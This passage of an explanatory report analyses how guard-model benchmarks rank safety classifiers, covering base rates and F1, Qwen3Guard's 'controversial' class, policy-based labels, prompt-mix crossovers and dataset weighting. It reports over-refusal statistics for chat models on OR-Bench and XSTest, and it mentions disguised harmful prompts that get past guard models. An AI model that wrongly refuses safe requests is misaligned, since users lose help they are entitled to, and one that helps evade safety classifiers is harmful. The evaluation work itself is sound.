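To check the cut-off, Harsh and colleagues repeated the scoring with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7. They concluded that the rankings were stable, and for detection rate they were. The five leading models kept their order throughout, apart from a tie for second place at 0.7. Their F1 order, however, reversed exactly. The last two columns of this table recalculate F1 from the published rates as if half of the prompts were harmful at each cut-off:

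| Guard model | F1, cut-off 0.3 | F1, cut-off 0.5 | F1, cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.3, half harmful | Cut-off 0.7, half harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 0.819 | 0.756 | 0.494 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.525 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| WildGuard | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.531 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| MD-Judge | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.543 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.553 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

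Among all 14 models, Qwen Guard (the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard) falls from first to tenth by F1.

Much of the reversal comes from the base rate. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts the number of harmful prompts from 71,852 to 19,372, or from 90.6% of the test set to 24.4%. The guard models' verdicts stay the same. Qwen Guard flags about 53,000 prompts at every cut-off, and Granite Guardian about 38,900. F1 can also be written as

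F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all harmful prompts)

so a model that flags a lot suffers badly when few prompts count as harmful. At a cut-off of 0.7, Qwen Guard's F1 could not have exceeded 0.54 even if it had caught every harmful prompt. Granite Guardian's actual score was 0.553.

In the published figures, Qwen Guard goes from 12.7 points ahead of Granite Guardian to 5.9 points behind, a swing of nearly 19 points. With the base rate fixed at 50% for both cut-offs, it goes from 6.5 points ahead to 1.6 behind, a swing of about 8. On this calculation, the base rate accounts for somewhat more than half of the swing. Fixing it at 24.4% instead raises that share to about five-sixths. Keeping the 0.7 labels but weighting the harmful prompts to make up 90.6% of the total puts Qwen Guard first again, at about 0.93, and Granite Guardian last, at 0.89.

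The rest of the swing comes from which prompts count as harmful. The other three datasets supply only 16% of the harmful prompts at a cut-off of 0.3, but 61% at 0.7. All five leading models detect most of those prompts, so their detection rates move closer together and Qwen Guard loses most of its advantage. At a fixed base rate of 50%, the five models score within two points of one another, so their order at 0.7 matters little.

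Harsh and colleagues defend the 0.5 cut-off partly by saying that F1 peaks there, but F1 is highest at 0.4 for all five leading models. The cut-off at which the candidates score best also isn't necessarily the one that labels the prompts correctly.

### Keeping a third class

A benchmark or guard model can use a third class to mark a prompt as contested and leave the decision to the operator. Qwen3Guard, the best-known example, has a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application.

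Genuinely controversial examples were scarce in the training data, so the Qwen Team manufactured the class from disagreement between models. The team had noticed that a model trained on a higher proportion of safe examples becomes more permissive and moves some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. It used this as follows:

1. Split the training data, about 1.19 million examples of prompts and responses, into two halves.
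2. Train two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. The first should be loose and the second strict.
3. Run both models on the second half. Where their verdicts conflict, label the example "controversial".
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every example gets a label.

(In step 2, the technical report pairs the ratios with the opposite models, which contradicts the team's own finding and is probably a mistake.) The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to clean up labelling errors.

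In practice, "controversial" therefore means that a strict and a loose version of a Qwen model labeled the prompt differently. This is a reasonable way to find prompts near the model's decision boundary, but people may not disagree about those prompts. A disguised attack that gets past only the loose model is classed as controversial, even though nobody who understood it would defend it. The method also misses prompts that divide people if both models give them the same label.

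An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial prompts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. The table gives the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter model on English prompts, in per cent, next to PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a competing guard model:

| Dataset | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
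| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

The mode that scores about 14 points higher on ToxicChat scores 15 points lower on Aegis. The Qwen Team attributes this to the datasets' policies, since ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation have more permissive labels than Aegis. It also observes that datasets disagree more about prompts than about responses. It suggests this is because some benchmark builders let a borderline prompt pass when the main model may well answer it safely, while others want to stop the risk at the input.

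The technical report gives Qwen3Guard an average of 90.0, above PolyGuard's 87.0. According to a note under the table, this average uses the better mode for each dataset. With either mode used for every dataset, the average falls to about 86, below PolyGuard's. The average for the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, likewise falls from 88.1 to about 84.7, below WildGuard's 85.8.

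The higher figure is partly defensible because operators can choose a mode, and an operator whose policy resembles ToxicChat's would choose loose. But operators have to choose before they see the results, and they need to know how their own policy treats borderline prompts. The Qwen Team chose after seeing the scores, and the competing models had no second mode to choose from.

The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the third class. Its F1 averages 85.8 over the same seven datasets. The matching version with the third class averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 with the better mode for each dataset. So the third class improves average F1 only when operators choose the better mode for each dataset.

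Tests by other researchers confirm that Qwen3Guard's ranking depends on its mode. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on five public prompt datasets and got an average F1 of 79.7 in strict mode and 84.0 in loose mode. WildGuard scored 80.4, which put it ahead of Qwen3Guard in strict mode but behind it in loose mode.

The effect is even larger in the 14-model study. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, which put Qwen Guard first by detection rate, at 84.0%. They report that counting "controversial" as safe would have reduced the model's detection rate to 46.8% and put it tenth. Its precision would have risen from 68.8% to 89.1%, moving it from eleventh to first on that measure, and its false-positive rate would have dropped from about 46% to 7%.

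The published rates also imply that Qwen Guard called about 30,000 prompts controversial, or 38% of the test set. The answer key marks 53% of those as harmful, close to the 55% for the whole test set. On this benchmark, then, a "controversial" verdict is almost no help in predicting whether the key marks a prompt as harmful.

Harsh and colleagues decided against scoring the third class separately, reasoning that a live system must either block a prompt or allow it. This is true of the simplest systems, but an application that can ask the user to clarify or send the prompt to a human reviewer could use a third class directly. Handling 38% of its traffic this way would be impractical, however.

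### Labelling against a written policy

The remaining option is to write down a policy and label each prompt by whether it breaks the rules. This doesn't settle whether a steamy love scene is harmful, but operators can read the policy and judge whether it resembles the rules their guardrail will have to enforce.

The cleanest evidence on how policy affects rankings comes from FlexBench, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues built from existing public datasets. It contains 2,000 prompts, which annotators sorted into five levels of severity using written criteria. The researchers then derived three answer keys from the same labels. The strict key allows only benign prompts, the moderate key also allows low-severity ones, and the loose key allows everything up to moderate severity. The table gives F1 in per cent for guard models with their ordinary verdicts:

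| Guard model | Strict key (50% harmful) | Moderate key (37.5% harmful) | Loose key (25% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| BingoGuard 8B | 81.0 | 79.1 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard | 79.0 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 |

Qwen3Guard's strict mode falls from first place to last, even though the prompts and its verdicts are the same. As in the 14-model study, part of the fall comes from the lower base rate. A lower base rate by itself reduces F1, so the increase in the loose mode's F1 from 58.0 to 66.7 must come from labels that match its verdicts better.

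FlexBench also has weaknesses. A language model proposed each label and a person checked it, which raised the labelling rate from about 25 to 90 items an hour but may have biased annotators towards the model's answer. They still rejected many suggestions, since agreement with the model was only 69.9% for prompts. Ding and colleagues also built the benchmark alongside their own guard model, FlexGuard, which was trained on similar severity criteria and has the best average score. The comparison between the other models is more reliable because the researchers have no obvious stake in it.

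A guard model that reads the policy at run time should handle such changes best, but the task is still hard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test that gave the models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models OpenAI developed them from.

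This way of scoring understates the models' accuracy on any single policy. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would require an accuracy of about 86% on each. (OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.) Even so, an operator who switches policies can't assume that a model able to read the new policy will follow it correctly.

A guardrail's score also depends on how well its policy matches the test's labels. OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.829 for both models on its own moderation dataset, using policies adapted from its internal rules. In the 14-model study, Harsh and colleagues gave the smaller model a policy prompt for each of their harm categories, and it detected only 24.9% of the harmful prompts, with an F1 of 0.38. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the test prompts were different. Still, most labels in that study came from a toxicity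 score rather than a written rule, so a model that follows a written policy closely can't be expected to reproduce them.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *GUARDSET-X*, also known as Poly-Guard, from written policies. They collected more than 150 official documents covering eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracted over 1,000 specific rules. For each rule, a language model with weak safety training wrote examples that break it. The researchers then had these examples rewritten to comply with the rule while keeping the same topic, which produced hard benign prompts.

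They tested 19 guard models, and the best one depended on the domain. The table shows F1 in per cent for four of them:

| Guard model | Messaging platforms | EU AI Act | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 76.8 | 50.8 | 85.9 | 83.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 85.0 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 76.9 | 89.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 83.5 |

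LLM Guard leads all 19 models on messaging, Granite Guardian on the EU AI Act and finance, and MD-Judge 2 on cybersecurity. Llama Guard 4 does well on cybersecurity but almost completely fails on the EU AI Act. The failure may reflect a different list of risks, since the Act prohibits practices such as subliminal manipulation, which few chatbot policies mention. The prompts also differ between domains, so GUARDSET-X, unlike FlexBench, can't separate the effect of the policy from that of the subject matter.

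Labelling by rule takes little work once the rules exist, which is how Kang and colleagues reached more than 100,000 examples. But if the language model wrote a weak violation, or left some harm in the rewritten version, the label is wrong. The policies also come mostly from Western institutions and global platforms, as the researchers acknowledge, so even a clear rule may draw the line in the wrong place for an operator elsewhere.

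## Choosing the mix of test prompts

Even with an answer key that everyone accepts, a tester has to decide how many plain and borderline prompts to include. A guard model's overall score averages its results on the two kinds, weighted by each kind's share of the test. If one guard model is better on plain prompts and another is better on borderline ones, the tester can put either first by changing the mix.

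### Where two guard models swap places

Suppose a share *b* of the test prompts is borderline and the rest are easy. A guard model that gets a share *E* of the easy prompts right and a share *H* of the borderline ones has an overall accuracy of

accuracy = (1 − b) × E + b × H

Guard model A gets 99% of easy prompts and 60% of borderline prompts right. Guard model B gets 95% and 75%. A's lead over B, in percentage points, is

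4 × (1 − b) − 15 × b = 4 − 19b

This is zero when b = 4/19, or about 21%. Below that share A leads, and above it B leads:

| Borderline share | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| 10% | 95.1% | 93.0% |
| 21% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 85.0% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 75.0% |

For any two guard models, the crossover share is

b* = (E_A − E_B) / [(E_A − E_B) + (H_B − H_A)]

which is A's lead on easy prompts divided by the sum of A's lead on easy prompts and B's lead on borderline ones. Good guard models tend to be close together on easy prompts and further apart on borderline ones, so the crossover often comes at a low share. If B were also better on easy prompts, there would be no crossover and the mix would not affect the order.

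Near the crossover, the ranking depends mostly on chance. With 25% borderline prompts, B leads by 0.75 percentage points, or seven or eight prompts in a test of 1,000.

Detection rates and false-positive rates average in the same way, over the harmful and the harmless prompts respectively. The F1 of a pooled test is also a weighted average of the F1 scores on its parts, but the weight of each part is the number of prompts flagged in it plus the number of harmful prompts in it. The weights therefore differ between guard models even on the same test, and a part in which a model flags many prompts counts for more in that model's F1.

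### How XSTest and OR-Bench supply hard prompts

A random sample of ordinary prompts contains very few that a safety system wrongly rejects, so benchmark builders have to write or generate such prompts. XSTest and OR-Bench are the usual sources of hard benign prompts in guardrail tests, although both were designed to test refusals by chat models.

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand. They listed ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one, then wrote 25 questions for each. Some questions use a word with two meanings, or a figure of speech such as making someone explode with laughter. Others name a harmless target, such as weeds, or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The rest ask for definitions, historical facts, public information, the private details of fictional characters, or the reasons for absurd discrimination, such as why white grapes should not have children.

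Splitting the prompts equally between the ten types is also a choice of mix. In the researchers' test, GPT-4 fully refused 13 of the 25 questions about fictional characters and only three of the other 225. Its overall refusal rate was 6.4%, but it would have been 1.3% without the questions about fictional characters.

Röttger and colleagues added the 200 unsafe questions to XSTest mainly to catch models that comply with everything, and warn that the questions are not a comprehensive safety test. Comparisons that report an F1 score on XSTest still use them as the harmful examples.

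Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the work in order to get far more prompts:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories.
2. The same model rewrote each request into five prompts that should sound risky but be safe.
3. Three other language models voted on whether each prompt was safe. If they rejected one, a further model answered it, and the researchers kept the prompt if the voters found the answer safe. About 80,000 prompts survived.
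4. To make a harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, the researchers took prompts that at least three of a panel of large chat models refused, and sampled about 1,000 of them.

The "safe" label is debatable for some prompts. One asks for legal ways to monitor someone's online activities, and another asks how to create street art while avoiding legal consequences.

### The bias in choosing prompts that models failed

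The last step in OR-Bench biases the results against the models on the panel. Suppose six equally good models each independently refuse 10% of safe prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts that at least three of them refused. Each panel model refuses about 51% of the remaining prompts, because the tester selected for its refusals. An equally good seventh model outside the panel still refuses 10% of them.

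Real models make similar mistakes, so the refusal rates of outsiders rise too, but not always by as much. The table compares refusal rates on the full set and on the hard subset:

| Chat model | On the panel | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, first version | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 14.9% | 91.0% |
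| Llama 2 7B | No | 16.5% | 87.4% |

Claude 3 Opus refused about a quarter as many safe prompts as GPT-3.5 Turbo on the full set, but 1.6 times as many on the hard subset. The order of the three Llama 2 models also reversed, and the one on the panel went from best to worst. Cui and colleagues suggest that the way they built the subset may explain the Llama reversal.

The handicap also extends to models related to those on the panel. Claude 3 Haiku was not on the panel, but its refusal rate rose from 20.9% to 96.2%, presumably because it refuses mostly the same prompts as Opus.

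Selecting the prompts that the panel rejects also concentrates labelling errors. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed their vote are in fact harmful. If the panel rejected 90% of those and 2% of the truly safe ones, harmful prompts would make up 45% of the rejected prompts, and each one that a guard model correctly flagged would count as a false positive. These rejection rates are invented, and the true share of harmful prompts may be much lower, but the researchers warn that the dataset may contain harmful or debatable prompts.

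A developer who tests a new guard model on prompts that older ones got wrong creates the same bias, but in favour of the new model. One remedy is to use different models for choosing prompts and for the final ranking. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), a system that generates new safety tests for chat models, used one panel of models to guide the difficulty of the prompts, another to select them, and a third for the ranking. This removes the direct handicap, though a ranked model may still be related to a model on one of the earlier panels.

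### Different datasets have different leaders

A tester who uses only existing datasets still chooses a mix. For the Qwen3Guard report, the Qwen Team tested seven competing guard models on seven English prompt datasets. Leaving Qwen3Guard itself aside, five of the seven competitors each lead on at least one dataset. The table gives their F1 scores in per cent, with the best of the seven in bold:

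| Dataset | PolyGuard | WildGuard | NemoGuard | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.5 | 70.8 | **75.6** | 53.8 | 69.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.1 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 | **82.1** |
| Aegis | **90.3** | 89.4 | 81.4 | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.3 | 80.7 | **86.8** | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | **100.0** | 99.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 83.7 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 98.9 | 75.2 | **99.0** | 60.6 |
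| WildGuardTest | 88.1 | **88.9** | 81.6 | 76.4 | 54.2 |
| Average | **87.0** | 85.8 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 70.4 |

ShieldGemma 9B ranks sixth of the seven guardrails on average but first on the OpenAI Moderation dataset. Some leads on individual datasets are tiny, such as Llama Guard 3's 0.1 points over WildGuard on HarmBench. Others are large enough to matter to a buyer whose prompts resemble the relevant dataset.

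Two of the leaders are playing at home. NVIDIA made both NemoGuard and Aegis 2.0, and the Allen Institute for AI made both WildGuard and WildGuardTest. A maker's training data often comes from the same source as its test data, and a cleaner experiment shows how much this can help. The developers of LR-Guard trained three versions of it, with the same design and the same base model, on three different datasets. They then tested every version on all three (F1 in per cent):

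| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | **88.0** | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | **88.9** | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | **83.7** |

Each version scores highest on its own dataset, by 5.7 to 13.3 points over the next best. PolyGuard's average lead over WildGuard in the previous table is only 1.2 points, so testing on either model's own dataset could be enough to decide which one ranks higher.

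Some of this advantage comes from learning the dataset's policy, which helps an operator with the same policy, but some comes from learning its style, which doesn't help any operator. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests simple classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. It measures them by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. One classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on test prompts from the same sources as its training data, but only 0.912 on datasets held out entirely from training. The gaps ranged from 8 to 16.5 points across the paper's four main models, and the paper attributes them to patterns specific to each dataset.

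### Public prompts and newly written ones

A guard model may have been trained on public test prompts, so its score on them can be too high. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts present a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

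Qwen3Guard had the best accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.3 scored 84.8% on the public prompts and 46.9% on the new ones. Only 10% of the test prompts were new, so Qwen3Guard came first overall. By the crossover formula, Granite Guardian 3.3 would have come out ahead of Qwen3Guard if more than 32% had been new.

Young concludes that all the models do much worse on unseen prompts than on public ones, and recommends judging guard models mainly by how little their accuracy falls. But the two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts and only 10 of the 145 unseen ones. A guard model that lets nearly everything through will be far more accurate on the public set, even if it detects the same share of harmful prompts in both.

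The published figures are detailed enough to separate the two effects. The last two columns of this table work out each model's detection rate, as a range because the results on the 10 new harmless prompts are unknown:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection, public | Detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
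| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Detection falls sharply for the three guardrails that lead on public prompts, but it may not fall at all for Llama Guard 3 8B. Llama Guard's accuracy drops by 26 points because the new set contains few harmless prompts, which it nearly always classifies correctly.

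The ranking on the new prompts has a similar problem, because a guard model that flagged everything would score 93% on them. Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 have the highest accuracy in the table on new prompts, but they allowed only about two-thirds of the harmless prompts in the full test. A small gap in accuracy between public and new prompts doesn't show that a guard model is good either, since a model that is mediocre on both can also have a small gap.

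Young, who wrote the new prompts, puts the margin of error on them at 8.2 points either way, so WildGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard there could be due to chance. Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt labeled as an attack comes from a person who claims to work for a vendor and asks about the process for accessing the vendor database, a question many companies would want their assistant to answer.

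Young suggests that contaminated training data may explain the drop but accepts that a difference in style or difficulty could also explain it. For someone choosing a guard model, the cause matters less than the fact that the ranking on familiar public attacks did not hold on these new ones.

### Harmful prompts against hard benign ones

A "borderline-heavy" test can be full of disguised harmful prompts or hard benign ones, and these favour opposite kinds of guard model. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested three Llama Guards and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the latter instructed to act as guard models. The gpt-oss models had the lowest miss rates on 6,795 harmful queries but the highest false-positive rates on 1,569 safe queries from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard-1K. They would therefore rank first on a test made only of the harmful queries and last on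 one made only of the safe queries.

About 84% of those safe queries come from OR-Bench-Hard-1K and carry its selection bias. The panel used to build that subset included Llama chat models, so the bias would be more likely to hurt the Llama Guards, which are also Llama models, than the gpt-oss models. The gpt-oss models still did worse than the Llama Guards.

The study mainly tested how guard models respond when an application looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The researchers added harmless Wikipedia passages to every query. On harmful queries, this changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. On safe queries, it changed about 14% of verdicts, but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. The passages made the models more likely to answer "safe", which improves accuracy on hard benign prompts and reduces it on harmful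 ones. Of the models tested, Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often on harmful queries (24%) and least often on safe ones, so a ranking by robustness also depends on which queries the tester chooses.

JavelinBench comes from Javelin, a company with a competing guardrail product. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), who work there, introduced the benchmark in *JavelinGuard* together with several of the company's guard models. These models are meant to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, not harmful content in general. The benchmark has 3,927 prompts, 28% of them malicious, and emphasises borderline cases and harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

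Javelin's Raudra4.2 came first with an accuracy of 96.2%, ahead of OpenAI's gpt-4o with 91.3%. The two make different errors:

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raudra4.2 | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| gpt-4o | 0.4% | 30.0% |

If malicious prompts made up less than about 6.6% of the test, and these rates stayed the same, gpt-4o would have the higher accuracy. Javelin's models were also better prepared. Their training data included hand-written borderline cases of the kind that cause false positives in existing guard models, much like the cases in the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that they gave gpt-4o only a short, unoptimised instruction.

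Still, JavelinBench is not easy for every Javelin model. Sharanga9 scored 98.8% on ToxicChat but 28.1% on JavelinBench, where it flagged 90% of the harmless prompts. Its ToxicChat score is less impressive than it looks, since only 2% of the prompts there count as attacks and a model that flagged nothing would score 98.0%. Its JavelinBench score is so far below those of the other Javelin models that a fault in the test run is also possible.

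### Weighting datasets of different sizes

When a comparison combines several datasets, the tester can give every prompt equal weight or every dataset equal weight. Artificial Analysis chose equal weight for datasets, so that ToxicChat, much the largest of its three, would not dominate:

| Dataset | Prompts | Share of prompts | Weight in the headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 70.3% | 33.3% |
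| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 23.5% | 33.3% |
| XSTest | 450 | 6.2% | 33.3% |

An XSTest prompt therefore counts about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. This weighting can change which guard model ranks higher. Suppose one model leads another by 3 points on ToxicChat but trails by 1 point on WildGuardTest and by 4 points on XSTest. It loses by 0.7 points overall if the datasets are weighted equally, but wins by 1.6 points if they are weighted by number of prompts.

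Weighting datasets by size gives most of the influence to whichever was easiest to collect. Equal weighting makes XSTest, a hand-written set of trick questions, count as much as real chatbot traffic. That may suit a buyer who worries about hard benign prompts, but it makes XSTest one-third of the mix, and no operator's traffic contains that high a share of such prompts.

NVIDIA is a partner in this comparison, and its Nemotron guard models are in the ranking. Artificial Analysis publishes the instructions it gave each model. None of the three datasets comes from NVIDIA, so its models have no obvious advantage of the kind WildGuard has on WildGuardTest. A partner could still benefit from the choice of datasets and weights, so readers should know about the partnership when they see the ranking.

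Equal weighting can produce odder results when the datasets are very unequal. Datta and Rajasekar average accuracy over five sets besides JavelinBench. Three are versions of NotInject with 113 harmless prompts each, one holds 971 harmless prompts from WildGuard, and one holds 6,690 attacks. The 339 NotInject prompts carry three-fifths of the weight, and harmless prompts carry four-fifths. On this average gpt-4o leads with 97.1%, and Raudra4.2 scores 92.8%. (These averages do not match the error rates published beside them, which imply about 94.5% for gpt-4o, 95.8% for Raudra4.2, and 97.0% for gpt-4.1-mini. An OpenAI model leads either way.)

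Other suites tilt the opposite way, toward harmful prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on another guard model, uses 19 groups of benchmarks drawn from 44 datasets. Seven of the groups contain no harmless prompts, so a guard model that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. A large number of datasets does not by itself make a test balanced. Similarly, IBM's six places in the top ten of the GuardBench leaderboard show only that it leads on GuardBench's particular mix of prompts.

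### Rankings that survive a change of mix

Some rankings are more stable. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ranked five general language models by F1 and found that the order stayed the same whichever of the seven datasets was left out. However, the models' scores were far apart, ranging from 0.44 to 0.82 with a gap of at least 0.03 between neighbours.

The Qwen Team's figures allow the same check on specialised guard models. Removing any one of the seven datasets except HarmBench leaves the order of all seven competitors unchanged. Without HarmBench, NemoGuard overtakes WildGuard for second place, and the two ShieldGemma models, which were 0.4 points apart, swap places. PolyGuard stays first whichever dataset is removed.

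So a ranking can be fairly stable even when five models split the top spots on individual datasets. But removing one of seven datasets is a much weaker test than using a quite different mix, because the other six remain. For example, dropping both HarmBench and Aegis puts NemoGuard ahead of PolyGuard, 84.7 to 84.0.

Even a small weight on HarmBench can decide which guardrail ranks second. WildGuard leads NemoGuard by 23.7 points on HarmBench and trails by 0.6 on the average of the other six datasets. By the crossover formula, it stays ahead as long as HarmBench has more than 2.4% of the total weight. A buyer has almost no reason to prefer either guardrail unless they care about the kind of plainly harmful request found in HarmBench, which is a good reason to prefer WildGuard.

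Even a stable average may combine tests that measure different things. Deniz and colleagues compared an established safety ranking of chat models with a ranking on newly generated attacks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was −0.016. The established ranking averaged nine tests, seven of whether a model refuses harmful requests and two of whether its output contains harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670. Averaging detection and false-positive tests for guard models could hide a similar conflict, as the results of the gpt-oss models suggest.

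### Whether a test should be mostly borderline

Plain prompts add little information once every serious candidate gets them right. Deniz and colleagues found a gap of only 1.1 points between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 chat models on one set of established safety tests. On newly generated attacks the gap was 8.3 points, and the largest model did worse than the smallest. Plain harmful prompts may also matter less in practice, since Young points out that the main model would probably refuse them even without a guardrail.

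Rarity is a poor reason to give disguised harmful prompts little weight. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it and pass it on to others, so the frequency of these prompts in last month's traffic is a weak guide to their frequency next month. A guard model that misses 40% of them has a serious weakness even if they are now only one prompt in 10,000.

Hard benign prompts are different because nobody is trying to send more of them, so their weight should reflect how often an application's users write them. Cui and colleagues similarly note that their benchmark's hard subset amplifies refusal rates and that the full set is closer to regular use. Claude 3 Opus's 91% refusal rate on the hard subset shows what kind of prompt it tends to refuse wrongly, but it would badly overstate how often the model refuses safe requests in general.

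Weighting easy and borderline prompts wrongly can lead a developer to choose a much worse guard model. Suppose 2% of an application's prompts are borderline. In 100,000 prompts, guard model A from the start of this section makes 1,780 errors (980 on easy prompts and 800 on borderline ones), while guard model B makes 5,400 (4,900 and 500). B would still score better on a test with equal numbers of easy and borderline prompts, even though it makes about three times as many errors in the application. B would be the right choice for a security company's assistant, where perhaps a third of the questions mention malware or break-ins.

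A test could also consist entirely of prompts that are hard for the guard model to classify and still contain few that would have led to harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven language models. That study used single questions and open models of moderate size, so the share might be higher with a persistent attacker or a more capable model.

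Borderline-heavy tests measure a skill that plain prompts can't, but they can't provide a single score that predicts performance in a particular application. Separate results for easy prompts, hard benign prompts and disguised harmful prompts let an operator weight each type to match the application's own traffic and risks, which isn't possible with only an overall average based on the tester's mix.

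## Choosing the score and the blocking threshold

Two testers who use the same prompts and labels can still rank the same guard models differently. They may use different scores, and a score sets how many false positives are worth accepting for one more detection. They may also run the models at different thresholds, which changes how many prompts each model flags.

### What each score rewards

A ranking by detection rate alone rewards flagging as much as possible, and a guard model that flags every prompt comes first. F1 penalises such a model through precision. Balanced accuracy penalises it more directly, by averaging the detection rate with the share of harmless prompts let through:

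balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

A guard model scores 0.5 if it flags everything or flags nothing. The formula doesn't include the share of harmful prompts, so the score stays the same when that share changes.

Balanced accuracy still involves a judgement about how serious each error is, because it gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false positives. If 7% of prompts are harmful, a point of detection is 0.7 prompts in every 1,000 and a point of false positives is 9.3, so one miss counts as much as about 13 false positives. That weighting may suit a service worried about weapons advice, but few operators would choose it for mild profanity.

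### How the base rate changes F1

With *D* for the detection rate, *F* for the false-positive rate and π for the base rate, F1 is

F1 = 2πD / (πD + (1 − π)F + π)

A guard model with 90% detection and 10% false positives has an F1 of 0.90 when half of the prompts are harmful. When only 7% are harmful, about the rate in ToxicChat, its F1 falls to 0.56, even though its detection and false positive rates are unchanged. In 1,000 prompts, it now correctly flags 63 and wrongly flags 93.

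The fall would matter less if it affected all guard models equally. The table adds a more cautious model, with 75% detection and 2% false positives, and a useless one that flags everything:

| Share of prompts that are harmful | 90% detection, 10% false positives | 75% detection, 2% false positives | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.86 | **0.95** |
| 50% | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.67 |
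| 7% | 0.56 | **0.74** | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.15 | **0.40** | 0.02 |

The first two swap places at a base rate of about 28%. When 90% of the prompts are harmful, the useless model beats both.

The same thing happens when a developer uses F1 to set a threshold. *Gate AI* (2026), a report on a security filter for language models, gives results for the filter at two thresholds. One keeps false positives to about 1%, and the other gives the highest F1:

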